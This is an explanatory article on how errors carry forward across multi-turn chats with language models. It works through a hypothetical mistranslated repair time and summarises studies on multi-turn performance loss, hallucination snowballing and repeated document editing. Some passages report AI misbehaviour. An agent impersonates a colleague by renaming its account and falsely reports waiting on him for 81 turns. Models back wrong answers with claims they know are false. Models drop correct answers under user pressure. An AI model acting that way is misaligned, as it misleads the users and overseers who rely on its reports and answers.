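# Cascading errors in multi-turn work with language models, and what users need to know to catch them

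## What a cascading error is, and why translation by chatbot raises the problem

A cascading error is a mistake at one step of a task that causes or worsens mistakes at later steps. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produce text by continuing the text they receive. In a long chat, much of that text is their own earlier output. A person may ask a chatbot to translate a letter, then summarize it, then draft a reply. If the translation is wrong, the summary and reply can both be wrong too, even if the chatbot did those later steps properly.

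Translation makes the problem acute. Most people who translate with a chatbot are lay users, meaning they have no training in translation or language technology. They often cannot read one of the two languages, so they have no direct way to see the first mistake.

### The repairman at "halb vier"

In a hypothetical case, a tenant in Germany who reads no German gets this message from the landlord: "Der Handwerker kommt am Dienstag um halb vier" ("The repairman is coming on Tuesday at 3:30"). The tenant pastes it into a chatbot, which mistranslates the time as 4:30. The tenant then makes three more requests in the same chat.

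| Step | What the chatbot produces | What would be right |
|---|---|---|
| English translation | The repairman is coming on Tuesday at 4:30 | 3:30 |
| Summary of the week's messages | Repairman, Tuesday, 4:30 p.m. | 3:30 p.m. |
| Calendar entry | Tuesday, 16:30, repairman | 15:30 |
| German reply to the landlord | Confirms Tuesday at 16:30 | 15:30 |

On Tuesday the repairman rings the doorbell at 3:30 and nobody answers. The landlord could have spotted the wrong time in the reply, but only by reading a routine confirmation closely.

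The people are made up, but German and British English do name half hours differently. German counts the half hour towards the coming hour, so *17 Telling time*, a lesson from the broadcaster Deutsche Welle, translates "halb drei", literally "half three", as half past two. Walter (2018), in *What time is it?*, a post for the Cambridge Dictionary blog, explains that English relates half hours to the hour before, and confirms to a reader that "half eight" in British English means half past eight. Translating "halb vier" word for word therefore gives an ordinary British expression for a time one hour too late. This doesn't show that chatbots often make this mistake, and a current model may well get the phrase right. The example is useful because a one-hour error in a single phrase is easy to follow.

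### What the model receives at each turn

In the basic arrangement, a language model keeps nothing between turns (a turn is one user message and the reply to it), though a chat gives the impression that it remembers. According to Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who build on the company's Claude models, the interface is stateless by default, so the developer's software sends the full conversation history, including the model's own replies, with every request. OpenAI describes the same procedure for its models. Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it. The earlier text still counts as input, and OpenAI bills for it at every turn.

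Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on multi-turn conversation, write this down formally. Let q be a user's message and r a reply. Before the fourth reply in a plain chat, the history is

h₄ = (q₁, r₁, q₂, r₂, q₃, r₃, q₄),

and the probability of any particular fourth reply depends on h₄, plus any extra material such as documents that the system has looked up. In the tenant's chat, q₁ contains the German original with "halb vier" in it. The replies r₁, r₂ and r₃ all contain the wrong time. When the chatbot comes to draft the answer to the landlord, the history holds one correct statement of the time, in German, and three wrong ones.

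Nothing in the conversation history marks earlier errors as wrong. In Anthropic's format, a message has a role, which identifies it as the user's or the assistant's, and content, but no field showing whether anyone has checked that content. Anthropic tells developers that earlier assistant messages need not come from Claude, since developers can write them themselves. The model receives replies it generated and replies a developer wrote in the same form.

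The model will not necessarily repeat the mistake. As long as the German sentence remains available, the model can process it afresh, arrive at 3:30 and correct the earlier replies. But every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text for a single request, and Li and colleagues note that long conversations may require truncation or summarisation once the history no longer fits. If a summary keeps "4:30" and drops "halb vier", the only evidence against the mistake is gone. The same happens if the tenant opens a new chat the next morning and pastes in only the English summary. Catching such errors therefore means watching the whole workflow, the series of requests that serve one purpose, whether it runs through one conversation or several.

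An error can also spread through the user. Li and colleagues distinguish tests with a transcript fixed in advance from interactive tasks, in which each reply affects the user's next message. Real chats are interactive. Having read "4:30", the tenant may type "put the repairman in my calendar for 4:30". The wrong time is then in the history as the user's own instruction, so a model that uses it is following the user's request.

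### Carrying an error forward, causing new ones, and piling them up

People use "cascading" loosely for at least three things. An error can pass unchanged from one step to the next, it can cause new and different errors, or several unrelated errors can build up over a long piece of work. The tenant's case is the first kind, since the summary, the calendar and the German reply all repeat one wrong time.

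Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, distinguished three patterns of error in agents, which are language models that carry out long tasks by choosing actions and using tools. They collected 95 failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. In 74 runs, an agent kept a faulty item and used it again, which they call contamination. That was about three times as common as a cascade, in which one error influenced several later events (23 runs). In 34 runs, a second fault with an independent cause also contributed to the final failure. The counts add up to more than 95 because one run can show more than one pattern. A language model annotated the runs without a human check of agreement, and none of the runs had a human user, so the proportions are weak evidence about ordinary chats.

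Plain reuse can make an error last a long time, as in a released run that Wang and colleagues retell. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for Turner's answer, never correcting its belief that Turner had the question. Conventional integrity checks would not have helped, since they establish only that a stored item is intact, and the researchers point out that an intact item can still be wrong. The tenant's calendar entry, for example, accurately copies a bad translation.

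An error can also cause new ones. Suppose the tenant asks whether there is time for a dentist's appointment from three to four on Tuesday, and the chatbot says there is, with half an hour to spare. That answer is false, and it appears in neither the landlord's message nor the translation. If the tenant books the appointment, correcting the time in the calendar later will not change the booking.

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gave early evidence that a model's own mistake can produce further ones. A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. When the researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions, the models often gave a wrong answer and then supported it with at least one incorrect claim. Shown those claims separately, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own as false and GPT-4 identified 87%. The models could therefore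 recognise most of the claims as false, but still made them when they had a wrong answer to justify. Both models are long superseded, and the study tested explanations within an answer rather than a chain of tasks, but it isolates the step that distinguishes cascading errors, in which one mistake causes another.

Errors can accumulate without one causing another. If the chatbot had also translated "Handwerker" as "plumber", the tenant might clear the cupboard under the sink for someone coming to mend a window. Correcting the time would not fix that second mistake. Wang and colleagues give the usual baseline for independent errors, which is that if each of N steps is correct with probability p, all of them are correct with probability p^N. With p at 0.99, that probability falls below one half at 69 steps. Over four steps with p at 0.95, it is about 0.81.

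The baseline fits the tenant's case badly because the steps depend on each other. Suppose the translation has a 0.95 chance of being right and the chatbot then copies the time perfectly. The whole chain then also has a 0.95 chance of being right, which is higher than the formula predicts. In the remaining cases, all four outputs are wrong. Wang and colleagues also stress that dependence can push the true figure well above or below p^N, and that recovery after an error can save the task.

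In the broad sense used at the start, an error counts as cascading whether it travels unchanged or causes new errors, because the later fault would not exist without the earlier one. Some researchers use a narrower definition. *Cascading Hallucination in Agentic RAG*, a 2026 paper on systems that retrieve documents before answering, reserves its term for false output that grows over several stages, seems increasingly confident, and stays locally coherent. The wrong repair time would not meet that definition because it does not grow, but it is locally coherent. The summary matches the translation, the calendar matches the summary, and the reply matches the calendar. A user could therefore find the mistake only by checking against the German original, not by comparing each output with the one before it.

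An error can also shrink. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models a chain in which each agent receives the original prompt and all earlier outputs. It expresses the change in false content over the whole chain as a single factor, which is below one if the false content shrank, near one if it persisted, and above one if it grew. The tenant's error would shrink if the summary contained only "repairman on Tuesday afternoon", which is true but less useful to somebody who has to be at home.

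### From the translation box to the chatbot

A translation can be judged on its fluency, which is how natural it reads in its own language, and its adequacy, which is how fully and correctly it carries the meaning of the source. If a message tells a tenant that the repairman is coming on Tuesday at 3:30, "The repairman come Tuesday on half past three" is poor in fluency but still tells the tenant when to be home. "The repairman is coming on Tuesday at 4:30" is fluent but inadequate, because it gets the time wrong, and the time is the detail that matters.

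Real adequacy errors can read just as smoothly. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (2025), a study of how lay users rely on imperfect translations, includes the Spanish sentence "Habían varias pantallas chicas", which means there were several small screens, with the English version "There were several girls in glasses." The English is grammatical but has nothing to do with screens. *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists cases from translated exam questions. In a Danish law question, a tract of 200 acres later becomes 200 hectares, about two and a half times the area. A French version of a medical question turns a boy with breast growth into a female patient, which changes the diagnosis.

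In a classic translation box, a user pastes in a text and gets back a translation, usually shown beside the source. Each new translation starts from scratch. Errors can still spread when people copy the output into letters and forms, but they have to copy it themselves, and they at least have the translation in front of them when they do.

A chatbot takes on the later steps as well. In one request, the tenant can ask it to read the landlord's message, add any appointments to the calendar and draft a polite reply in German, and never see an English translation. Carpuat, Asscher and colleagues (2025) warn in *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* that translation can become covert within broader workflows, which makes its reliability even harder for users to assess. They also recall an older division of uses into getting the gist of a foreign text, publishing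 a translation for others, and communicating back and forth. The acceptable amount of error differs for each. The tenant starts out wanting the gist of a message and ends up sending a commitment in a language they cannot read, and nothing along the way shows them that the translation now needs to be more accurate.

Many people are at risk. Carpuat and colleagues cite an estimate of more than a billion users of machine translation in 2021, of whom 99.97% were not professional translators. They also report a survey of 2,520 public service professionals in the United Kingdom, a third of whom had used machine translation at work, mostly in health and social care. Formal training was uncommon, and many used public tools such as Google Translate and ChatGPT.

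People who don't know the language can use back-translation as a check, translating the output back into the original language and comparing the result with the original text. The tenant could have the German reply translated into English before sending it. Savoldi, Ramponi and colleagues (2025) observe in *Translation in the Hands of Many* that lay users often do this to gain confidence, and that its soundness is still disputed.

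The question about cascading errors in translation by lay users also comes from Savoldi and colleagues. They first posted their position paper in February 2025, and it appeared that November in the proceedings of EMNLP, a major conference on language processing. They use existing research to argue how the design of translation systems could serve ordinary people better, focusing on usability, trust and literacy. They write that machine translation literacy, roughly the knowledge and habits a person needs to use automatic translation well, must evolve to address new failures of language models, "such as cascading errors across multiple requests".

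Savoldi and colleagues give the point only that one sentence. They do not define the phrase or illustrate it, and they ran no experiments with participants. Still, their surrounding argument makes the worry reasonable. Users who don't know one of the languages are more vulnerable to errors, and fluent output can falsely signal reliability. The confident tone of language models makes that worse. The paper does not measure how often errors carry over from one request to the next, or how much damage they do.

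## How a wrong reply early in a conversation affects later replies

*LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft and Salesforce, measures a problem closely related to the one Savoldi and colleagues warn about. Models' average performance was 39% lower when they received the details of a task one message at a time than when they received them all at once. The paper first appeared in May 2025 and then at ICLR, a large machine learning conference. Several later experiments reuse its method.

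People often send a request that leaves out details the model needs, then add them as they think of them. The model must ask for the missing details or guess them, and a wrong guess stays in the conversation history. Laban and colleagues attribute much of the drop in performance in these conversations to models relying too heavily on early guesses. Later experiments tested this explanation directly and only partly supported it.

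### One task, given whole or in pieces

The experiment starts from existing test instructions with known correct answers, 90 to 120 for each of six kinds of task: writing Python functions, querying databases, issuing commands to other software, solving school maths problems, captioning tables, and summarising about twenty documents with citations. A language model split each instruction into pieces, which the paper calls shards, and reworded them as chat messages. The first piece gives the general aim, and each later one adds a detail. The researchers then reviewed and edited the pieces by hand.

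In one of the maths problems, a boy called Jay wants 60 snowballs. He makes 20 an hour, but two melt every 15 minutes, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. When the problem is split across turns, the first turn asks only how long Jay will take to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns add that the fight is with his sister, that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, that he wants 60, and finally that some melt. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours. That answer is sensible given what the model has read so far, but the model has to drop it once the user mentions the melting.

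| Condition | What the model receives | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | Baseline |
| CONCAT | All the reworded pieces as a list in one message | Shows whether the rewording does harm |
| SHARDED | At most one new piece per message, with a reply after each | Shows the effect of learning the details gradually |

In the SHARDED condition, GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and revealed whichever piece best suited the conversation, so a tested model that asked a good question could get the detail it needed. Nobody told the tested model that details would arrive late. Software checked each reply for a complete answer and scored any it found. The conversation ended with the first correct answer or when the pieces ran out, and the best attempt counted. This scoring favours SHARDED, because the other two conditions allow only one attempt.

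### A small loss of ability and a large loss of consistency

The researchers tested 15 models from eight families, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model went through each instruction ten times in each condition, which came to more than 200,000 simulated conversations. The repetition matters because a model can produce a good answer on one run and a bad one on the next from the same input. For N runs of an instruction with scores S₁ to S_N, each between 0 and 100, the paper defines three measures:

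- average performance, P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- aptitude, A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- unreliability, U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does on a good run, and unreliability is how much worse it does on a bad one.

A made-up case from the paper shows why the average alone is not enough. Suppose a model always solves nine of ten problems when it gets them whole and never solves the tenth. Its average and aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. When the problems arrive in pieces, its average drops to 60. This could mean that it now always solves six problems and never the other four, which gives an aptitude of 60 and an unreliability of 0. It could also mean that it solves the same nine as before, but each in only six or seven runs out of ten, so its aptitude stays at 90 while its unreliability rises to 90. In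 the second case, the model can still do nearly everything it could before, but a user can't rely on it to do so in a single conversation.

The results look more like the second case. Aptitude fell by about 16% on average from FULL to SHARDED, while unreliability rose by 112%. The best and worst runs for a typical instruction differed by about 50 points. The rewording explains little of this, since models in the CONCAT condition kept 95.1% of their FULL performance.

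GPT-4o's average scores show how the loss varied by task.

| Task | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 88.4 | 82.9 | 61.3 |
| Database queries | 93.6 | 91.7 | 42.3 |
| Commands to software | 96.1 | 97.1 | 65.0 |
| Table captions | 42.1 | 32.2 | 20.5 |
| School maths | 93.8 | 91.9 | 67.9 |
| Summaries | 23.9 | 23.9 | 10.6 |

The paper's introduction gives the overall loss as a fall from about 90 points to 65, which is 28% in relative terms. The 39% figure is the average of the relative losses on each task, so it gives GPT-4o's fall from 23.9 to 10.6 on summaries as much weight as its fall from 93.8 to 67.9 in maths.

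Stronger models lost about as large a share of their FULL performance as weaker ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64.5%, and Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smallest models tested, kept 62.5%. Models that write out their reasoning before replying did no better. The two tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, kept 64.1% and 60.8%.

Splitting an instruction across just two messages was enough to make GPT-4o much less reliable. The researchers tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 31 instructions, varying the number of pieces from one to eight. GPT-4o's unreliability was 19 points with one piece, 49 with two and 71 with eight. These instructions were more complicated than average, though, and the test covered only two models.

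Another test in the paper comes close to showing a cascade. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects a model's choice of words. Setting it to zero reduced GPT-4o's unreliability from 17.8 to 2.8 on whole instructions. In split conversations, unreliability was still 29.7, even when the simulated user's temperature was also zero. In practice, tiny differences remain at that setting, and the paper's explanation is that a single different word in an early turn can change the rest of the conversation. Such a change has much less room to develop in a short answer to a complete question.

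### Four suspected causes

One conversation in the paper shows a model carrying an early error into later replies. The user asks Llama 3.1 8B for the total calories in Andrew's pastries but gives no details. Instead of asking for them, the model invents four pastries, including a chocolate croissant and a raspberry mille-feuille, and estimates the calories in each. The user then mentions 200 mini cinnamon rolls, and the model adds them to its invented list, guessing 85 calories each. It does the same with 300 mini blueberry muffins, guessing 120 calories each.

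Next the user explains that a mini pastry has about a third of the calories of a normal one. The model also applies this to the croissant and the other items it invented. When the user says that a normal cinnamon roll has 600 calories, the model correctly calculates 40,000 for the rolls. When the user says that a normal muffin has 450, it correctly calculates 45,000 for the muffins, but gives that as its final answer. The correct total is 85,000, but the model never adds the two figures.

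The invented pastries don't appear in the final figure, so the final error isn't a wrong number carried over from an earlier reply. Laban and colleagues think the early inventions made the conversation needlessly complicated, until the model lost track of the original question. That is plausible, but one conversation can't establish it. They looked for patterns across their records and proposed four causes.

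The first is answering too soon. In the Python and maths tasks, conversations averaged 30.9 when the model first tried a full answer in the opening fifth of the conversation, and 64.4 when it waited until the last fifth.

The study also found that models rely on their earlier attempts. Answers grew longer over a conversation, and in four of the tasks the final answers were 20% to 300% longer than answers to instructions given all at once. Even correct Python programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 when the model had the full instruction from the start. The extra length suggests that the models kept material from discarded guesses.

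A third pattern is that documents from the middle of the conversation were cited less often in the summary task, where the user supplied new documents at every turn. By the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and 13% to documents from the first, but only 8% each to those from the second and third.

The last suspected cause is reply length. Conversations with the shortest replies averaged 40.7 points and those with the longest averaged 35.6, perhaps because longer replies contain more assumptions. The exception was tasks involving commands to software, where conversations with the shortest replies scored lowest.

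All four rest on comparing conversations that happened to go differently. The comparison of reply lengths is at least between runs of the same model on the same instruction. The comparison of early and late answers pools different problems, some of which may have been both tempting to answer early and hard to get right.

The set-up is also artificial. The simulated user always states the aim first, supplies every detail by the end and seldom objects to anything. All the main tasks are in English and have answers that software can score. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse because real users are less orderly. But real conversations could also go better, since a person who asked about Andrew's baking and got a calorie count for a croissant might well object.

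The same researchers ran a small extra test on translation and found no loss from splitting the text. They had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translate 30 ten-sentence German documents into English, either whole or two sentences at a time. They scored the results with BLEU, an automatic measure of how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference translation. GPT-4o scored 35.9 with whole documents and 40.9 with split ones, and GPT-4o-mini scored 41.7 and 42.1.

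"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" explains that models did not get lost when translating a document in pieces because they can translate most sentences without knowing the others, so new sentences don't change the existing translation. It adds that BLEU, the metric used to score the translations, is poor at detecting problems that span a whole document. A tenant who pastes in a landlord's letter for translation, one paragraph at a time, is therefore not in the situation where models got lost. A tenant who asks for a reply accepting Tuesday, and mentions afterwards that Tuesday is a working day, is much closer to that situation.

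### What happens without the model's earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies make its later ones worse, removing them should help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, using real chats from two public collections. They had GPT-5.2 and three smaller open models answer the same user messages with the full history and with several reduced versions of it. GPT-5 then compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better.

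Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than keeping the full reply. Keeping only the most recent exchange often worked as well as keeping everything. Keeping only the user's messages lowered quality modestly, and removing all history lowered it a lot. A little history was often enough partly because 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own, since people use one chat for several unrelated questions.

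Huang and colleagues also give an example of an error caused directly by an earlier reply. A user asked for code that groups data with a method called UMAP, and later asked for a different method, t-SNE. The model copied a setting that suited UMAP from the old code, which broke the new program. It wrote a correct program when the old code was removed from the history. However, the study mainly measured another model's preferences, which are weaker evidence than whether an answer is right or wrong.

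*What If LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) used right and wrong answers and tested five models, two of them from 2026, on the 627 split instructions of Laban and colleagues. On a scale of 0 to 100, the gap between scores on whole and split instructions was 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for the small open model Qwen3-14B. Grok had the highest score on whole instructions but not the smallest gap, so a model's performance on a single complete request is a poor guide to its performance in a conversation.

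The team then replayed 2,973 of the finished conversations. They kept the user's recorded messages, replaced every earlier reply from the model with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write its last reply again. The average score rose 2.7 points, from 55.0 to 57.7 (.027 on the paper's own scale). That is about a seventh of the average gap between whole and split instructions, so most of the loss remained even without the model's earlier replies.

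The average effect is small because large gains and losses partly offset each other. In the tasks with a right or wrong answer, the replacement turned 303 of 595 failures (50.9%) into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes (14.7%) into failures. Scores rose by 22.3 points for commands to software. They fell by 13.3 points for Python functions, presumably because a half-finished program is useful to a model that has to complete it. Four models improved on average, and DeepSeek got worse by 14.9 points.

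Shorter input does not explain the gains. In a subset of 264 conversations, the team repeated "Acknowledged" until each replacement had as many words as the original reply. Scores rose by 6.8 points, almost the same as the 6.9 points with a single word.

It is unclear why so much of the loss remains. With the original replies gone, the model has the same details as in the CONCAT condition, where Laban and colleagues found almost no loss, but the details are spread over several messages. Spreading them out may itself cause some of the loss. A string of replies that all read "Acknowledged" is also an odd history for a model to continue, and may cause other problems.

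Li and colleagues next changed one reply at a time, a procedure they call Turn Surgery. They selected 237 conversations in which the split version had gone clearly worse than the whole one. They replaced each earlier reply separately with "Acknowledged" and had the model rewrite every later reply, with the user's messages unchanged. In 63.7% of the conversations, at least one replacement improved the result. Among the 157 whose answers could be marked right or wrong, changing a single reply could turn 48.4% from failure to success.

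These percentages overstate what a typical edit does. The team tried about six edits per conversation, each replacing a different earlier reply, and counted the conversation as a success if any one of them helped. The selected conversations had also all gone badly the first time, so some would have improved on a second run even without an edit. Of the individual replacements, 31.5% helped, 57.6% changed nothing and 10.8% did harm. When the team repeated 60 of the strongest edits twice more, only 43 gave the same kind of result each time.

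To separate the effect of editing a reply from the effect of rerunning the conversation, the researchers also reran the same stretches of 40 Qwen3-14B conversations with the original reply left in place. Editing still did better, by 8.5 points on average. Of the 219 edits, 57 did better than the plain rerun, 127 did the same and 35 did worse. Earlier replies therefore affect later ones, at least in this model, though by less than the 63.7% figure suggests.

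The harmful replies were not concentrated at the start. Edits to earlier replies helped slightly more often than edits to later ones, and an edited reply's distance from the final message made almost no difference. A user looking for the reply where a conversation went wrong can't assume it was the first. The user's messages stayed fixed in the experiment, so the results don't include any changes a person would have made to their own messages after reading a different reply.

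One bad reply makes all the later ones worse in some conversations, but in others the earlier replies have no effect or are helpful. Much of the remaining trouble seems to come from the difficulty of combining details scattered across the conversation.

Errors also appear to cascade in medical conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) collected conversations from a Reddit forum where patients ask verified physicians questions, and gave the patients' questions to five models in order. GPT-5 replied wrongly 38.6% of the time after a wrong reply, but only 6.3% of the time after a correct one. Across the five models, a wrong reply was between 1.9 and 6.1 times as likely after another wrong reply as after a correct one.

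Munnangi and Savage tested whether the models' own earlier mistakes lowered their later scores by replacing the models' earlier replies with the physicians' answers. Scores fell for GPT-5, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, although they should have risen if those mistakes were the cause. GPT-5's score on the third question dropped from 59.0 to 50.0. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 clearly improved, by 3.6 points.

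The researchers conclude that follow-up questions are mostly just harder than first questions. A difficult case can produce several wrong replies in a row without any of them causing the next. The swap changed length as well as correctness, since the physicians' replies averaged 62 words and GPT-5's averaged 386, and a model's own longer answers may help it answer later questions. Even so, several errors in a row are weak evidence of a cascade unless someone has also tested what happens when the first error is removed.

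### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

One way to test how an early error affects later replies is to plant one in a conversation and see what follows. A model's own errors can also lead to further errors. In their 2023 study of snowballing hallucinations, Zhang and colleagues give the example of 9677, which is prime. GPT-4 said it was not, and explained that 13 × 745 makes 9677. The product is 9685, and when asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly said no.

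Part of the problem was that the models answered before reasoning. They began with "Yes" or "No" in more than 95% of cases, and the text that followed had to fit that answer. The models got far more answers right when Zhang and colleagues asked them to think step by step first. However, a mistake in the reasoning could still lead to further false claims, and GPT-4 produced such claims in about 95% of its remaining failures.

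*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested models over long conversations rather than single replies, using a task that required no guessing. The model gets a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn the user names one word, and the model looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Most of the models tested were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model in the first group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

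The researchers then rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals were wrong, and measured its accuracy on turn 100. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so only a new mistake lowered the score. This separates errors that are merely carried forward from errors that cause new ones, which are hard to tell apart in ordinary conversations.

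The models made more new errors when the history contained more errors, and larger models were just as susceptible. Systems such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 were almost perfect on turn 100 after a clean history, but did worse as the share of planted errors grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this happens because much of a model's training consists of continuing a text in the most likely way, and a text full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more of them. The same tendency helps a model follow a few good examples from a user.

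Qwen3 models with thinking switched on were the one clear exception. They wrote out their reasoning before each answer and did equally well whatever the history contained, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Training that rewards correct results may have reduced the influence of the earlier text. The models also worked out each turn without referring back to their previous answers. Telling a model without this training to check its own answers did not fully solve the problem.

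Reasoning gave no such protection in Laban and colleagues' experiment, where o3 and DeepSeek-R1 got lost like the other models. This is probably because the tasks differ. In the adding task, every turn contains what the model needs to get that turn right. When an instruction is split across turns, the model has to fill a gap, and if a reasonable guess is wrong, nothing in the conversation shows it until the missing detail arrives. The tenant's repair time resembles the adding task only while the German message is in the history.

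### When the user changes course or suggests a mistake

Errors sometimes start with the user, who may change their mind, add conditions or move from one task to the next. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, built such conversations backwards from problems with known answers. The last turn always contains the original problem. In earlier turns, the user may withhold a detail, give one and later change it, or ask for a different but related task. For example, a user might look for a restaurant in New York, narrow the search to Brooklyn, and then ask the model to book a table.

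On school maths problems, GPT 5.5 scored 99.0% when it got the whole problem at once. After six changes, two of each type, it scored 80.5%. Some types of change were much more harmful than others.

| Changes before the final answer | GPT 5.5 on school maths |
|---|---|
| None | 99.0% |
| Two details revealed late | 96.0% |
| Two details changed | 97.0% |
| Two switches to another task | 87.5% |
| All six | 80.5% |

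The researchers also had GPT 5.1 state, at the end of each turn, what the user currently wanted. It was right 98% of the time after the user added two late details and 96% after the user changed two details, but only 82% after the user switched tasks twice. It did even worse when the user added further details after a switch, since it then had to combine facts from before the switch with new ones from after it.

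People switch tasks while carrying details over when they ask for a translation, then a summary, then a reply. These figures come from maths problems, so they may not apply to that sequence. Tack and colleagues found a different pattern in a web search task, where late details hurt GPT 5.5 most, lowering its score from 65% to 46%, while switches lowered it by only three points. But a user who corrects a single detail, such as the day of an appointment, seems to face less risk than the earlier experiments suggested.

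A user can also suggest something false. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice medical questions into conversations. The model first chooses between the right answer and a wrong one. Each later message suggests another wrong answer, and if the model switches, the conversation ends and counts as a failure. The researchers compared 17 models' results in these conversations with the same models' accuracy when they saw all the options at once.

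On difficult cases from the journals of the American Medical Association, GPT-5.2 lost only 2.3 points when defending a correct answer. When the right answer was removed and the model had to defend "none of the above", it lost 29.5 points. On questions from the United States licensing exam, all the models together lost an average of 16.4 points when defending a correct answer and 32.4 when defending "none of the above".

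Repeated suggestions also make a model more likely to abandon its answer, since each one is another chance to switch. Guo and colleagues found that when models moved off "none of the above", many accepted right and wrong suggestions at nearly the same rate, so switching was often no sign that the model had recognised a better answer.

This matters for anyone who tries to understand a foreign text by suggesting possible meanings. If the tenant asks whether "Handwerker" means the plumber, then the electrician, then the caretaker, the correct reply to all three may be a firm "no", since the word covers tradespeople in general. The models in this study were worst at maintaining that kind of answer, though nobody has run the same test on translation.

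### Newer models

The models in the original experiment date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones appear to lose fewer points. In the rerun by Li and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and GPT-4o lost 19.3 under the same conditions. Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Averaged over the six tasks, GPT-4o lost 28 points in the original experiment but 19 in the rerun, which used the same instructions. The rerun scored only the final reply, which should, if anything, have made it harsher. Running the models at temperature zero may explain part of the difference.

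The same caution applies to the results in maths. GPT-4o lost 26 points in the original experiment, while GPT 5.5 lost three when Tack and colleagues held back two details. But their conversations contained fewer late details, and their simulated user introduced them with phrases such as "Wait, I forgot to mention", which make the change obvious.

Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, repeated the experiment in September 2026 with systems that look up documents before they answer. They tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Luna, though most were smaller open ones. The questions needed several facts, such as the birthplace of the director of a certain film, and the simulated user gave the clues one at a time. Across 1.5 million conversations, answer quality was 11.7% lower in relative terms than when the user gave the whole question at once, and unreliability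 was 47% higher. The loss in quality grew to 16.3% when the software searched with only the user's latest message rather than all the user's messages, and was 17% without any documents.

Part of the loss came before the conversation had any effect. For some search methods, rewording the question as a list of chat messages was enough to turn up worse documents, even when all the messages arrived together. Handa and Azad call this "lost in translation". With other methods, the system found the right documents, but the model failed to combine the facts across turns. The tasks are too different to count the smaller losses of 11.7% and 17% as progress from the original 39%. GPT-5.6 Luna and Grok 4.5 are the newest models in any of these experiments, and neither is among the strongest available at the end of 2026.

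## How errors build up when a document is edited again and again

Starting a new chat removes the model's old replies, but not the errors in a document the user carries over. Suppose the tenant keeps a file of notes in English about the flat, with appointments, phone numbers and rent payments. Once a week the tenant opens a new chat, pastes in the file, asks for a change and saves the result. The file now includes the wrong time for the repairman, and the German message that could correct it is in an old chat.

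Repeated editing can also introduce errors into lines that were correct. In a plain chat, a model changes one line of a file by writing out the whole file again, and it can get any other line wrong. When asked to add a rent payment, it might also swap two digits in the landlord's phone number. The next chat then starts from the file with the wrong number.

### The arithmetic of repeated edits

Let p be the probability that an edit introduces an error. (In the formula p^N given earlier, p was the probability that a step is right, so the letter now means the opposite.) If the edits are independent and nobody corrects anything, the probability that a document is still free of errors after n edits is

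(1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 0.02 and n = 20, this comes to 0.67. A model that makes a mistake in one edit out of 50 therefore leaves a third of documents with at least one mistake after 20 edits. After 35 edits, more than half do.

In practice, users and models do correct some errors. Let r be the probability that an edit puts a faulty document right, and let wₙ be the share of documents that are faulty after n edits. Then

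wₙ = wₙ₋₁(1 − r) + (1 − wₙ₋₁)p.

The first term counts the faulty documents that stay faulty, and the second counts the clean ones that go wrong. If all the documents start out clean, the solution is

wₙ = p/(p + r) × [1 − (1 − p − r)ⁿ].

Suppose each round of edits has probability p of spoiling a correct document and probability r of repairing a spoiled one. As the number of rounds grows, the share of spoiled documents settles at p/(p + r), where each round repairs as many documents as it spoils. With p = 0.02 and r = 0.1, that share is about 17%.

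| Edits | Faulty documents without repair | Faulty documents with r = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10% | 8% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 20 | 33% | 15% |
| 50 | 64% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 17% |

Repair makes little difference over five edits but a large difference over fifty. The long-run share depends only on the ratio of the repair rate, r, to the error rate, p, so doubling the repair rate lowers the share as much as halving the error rate. Either change would reduce it from 17% to 9%.

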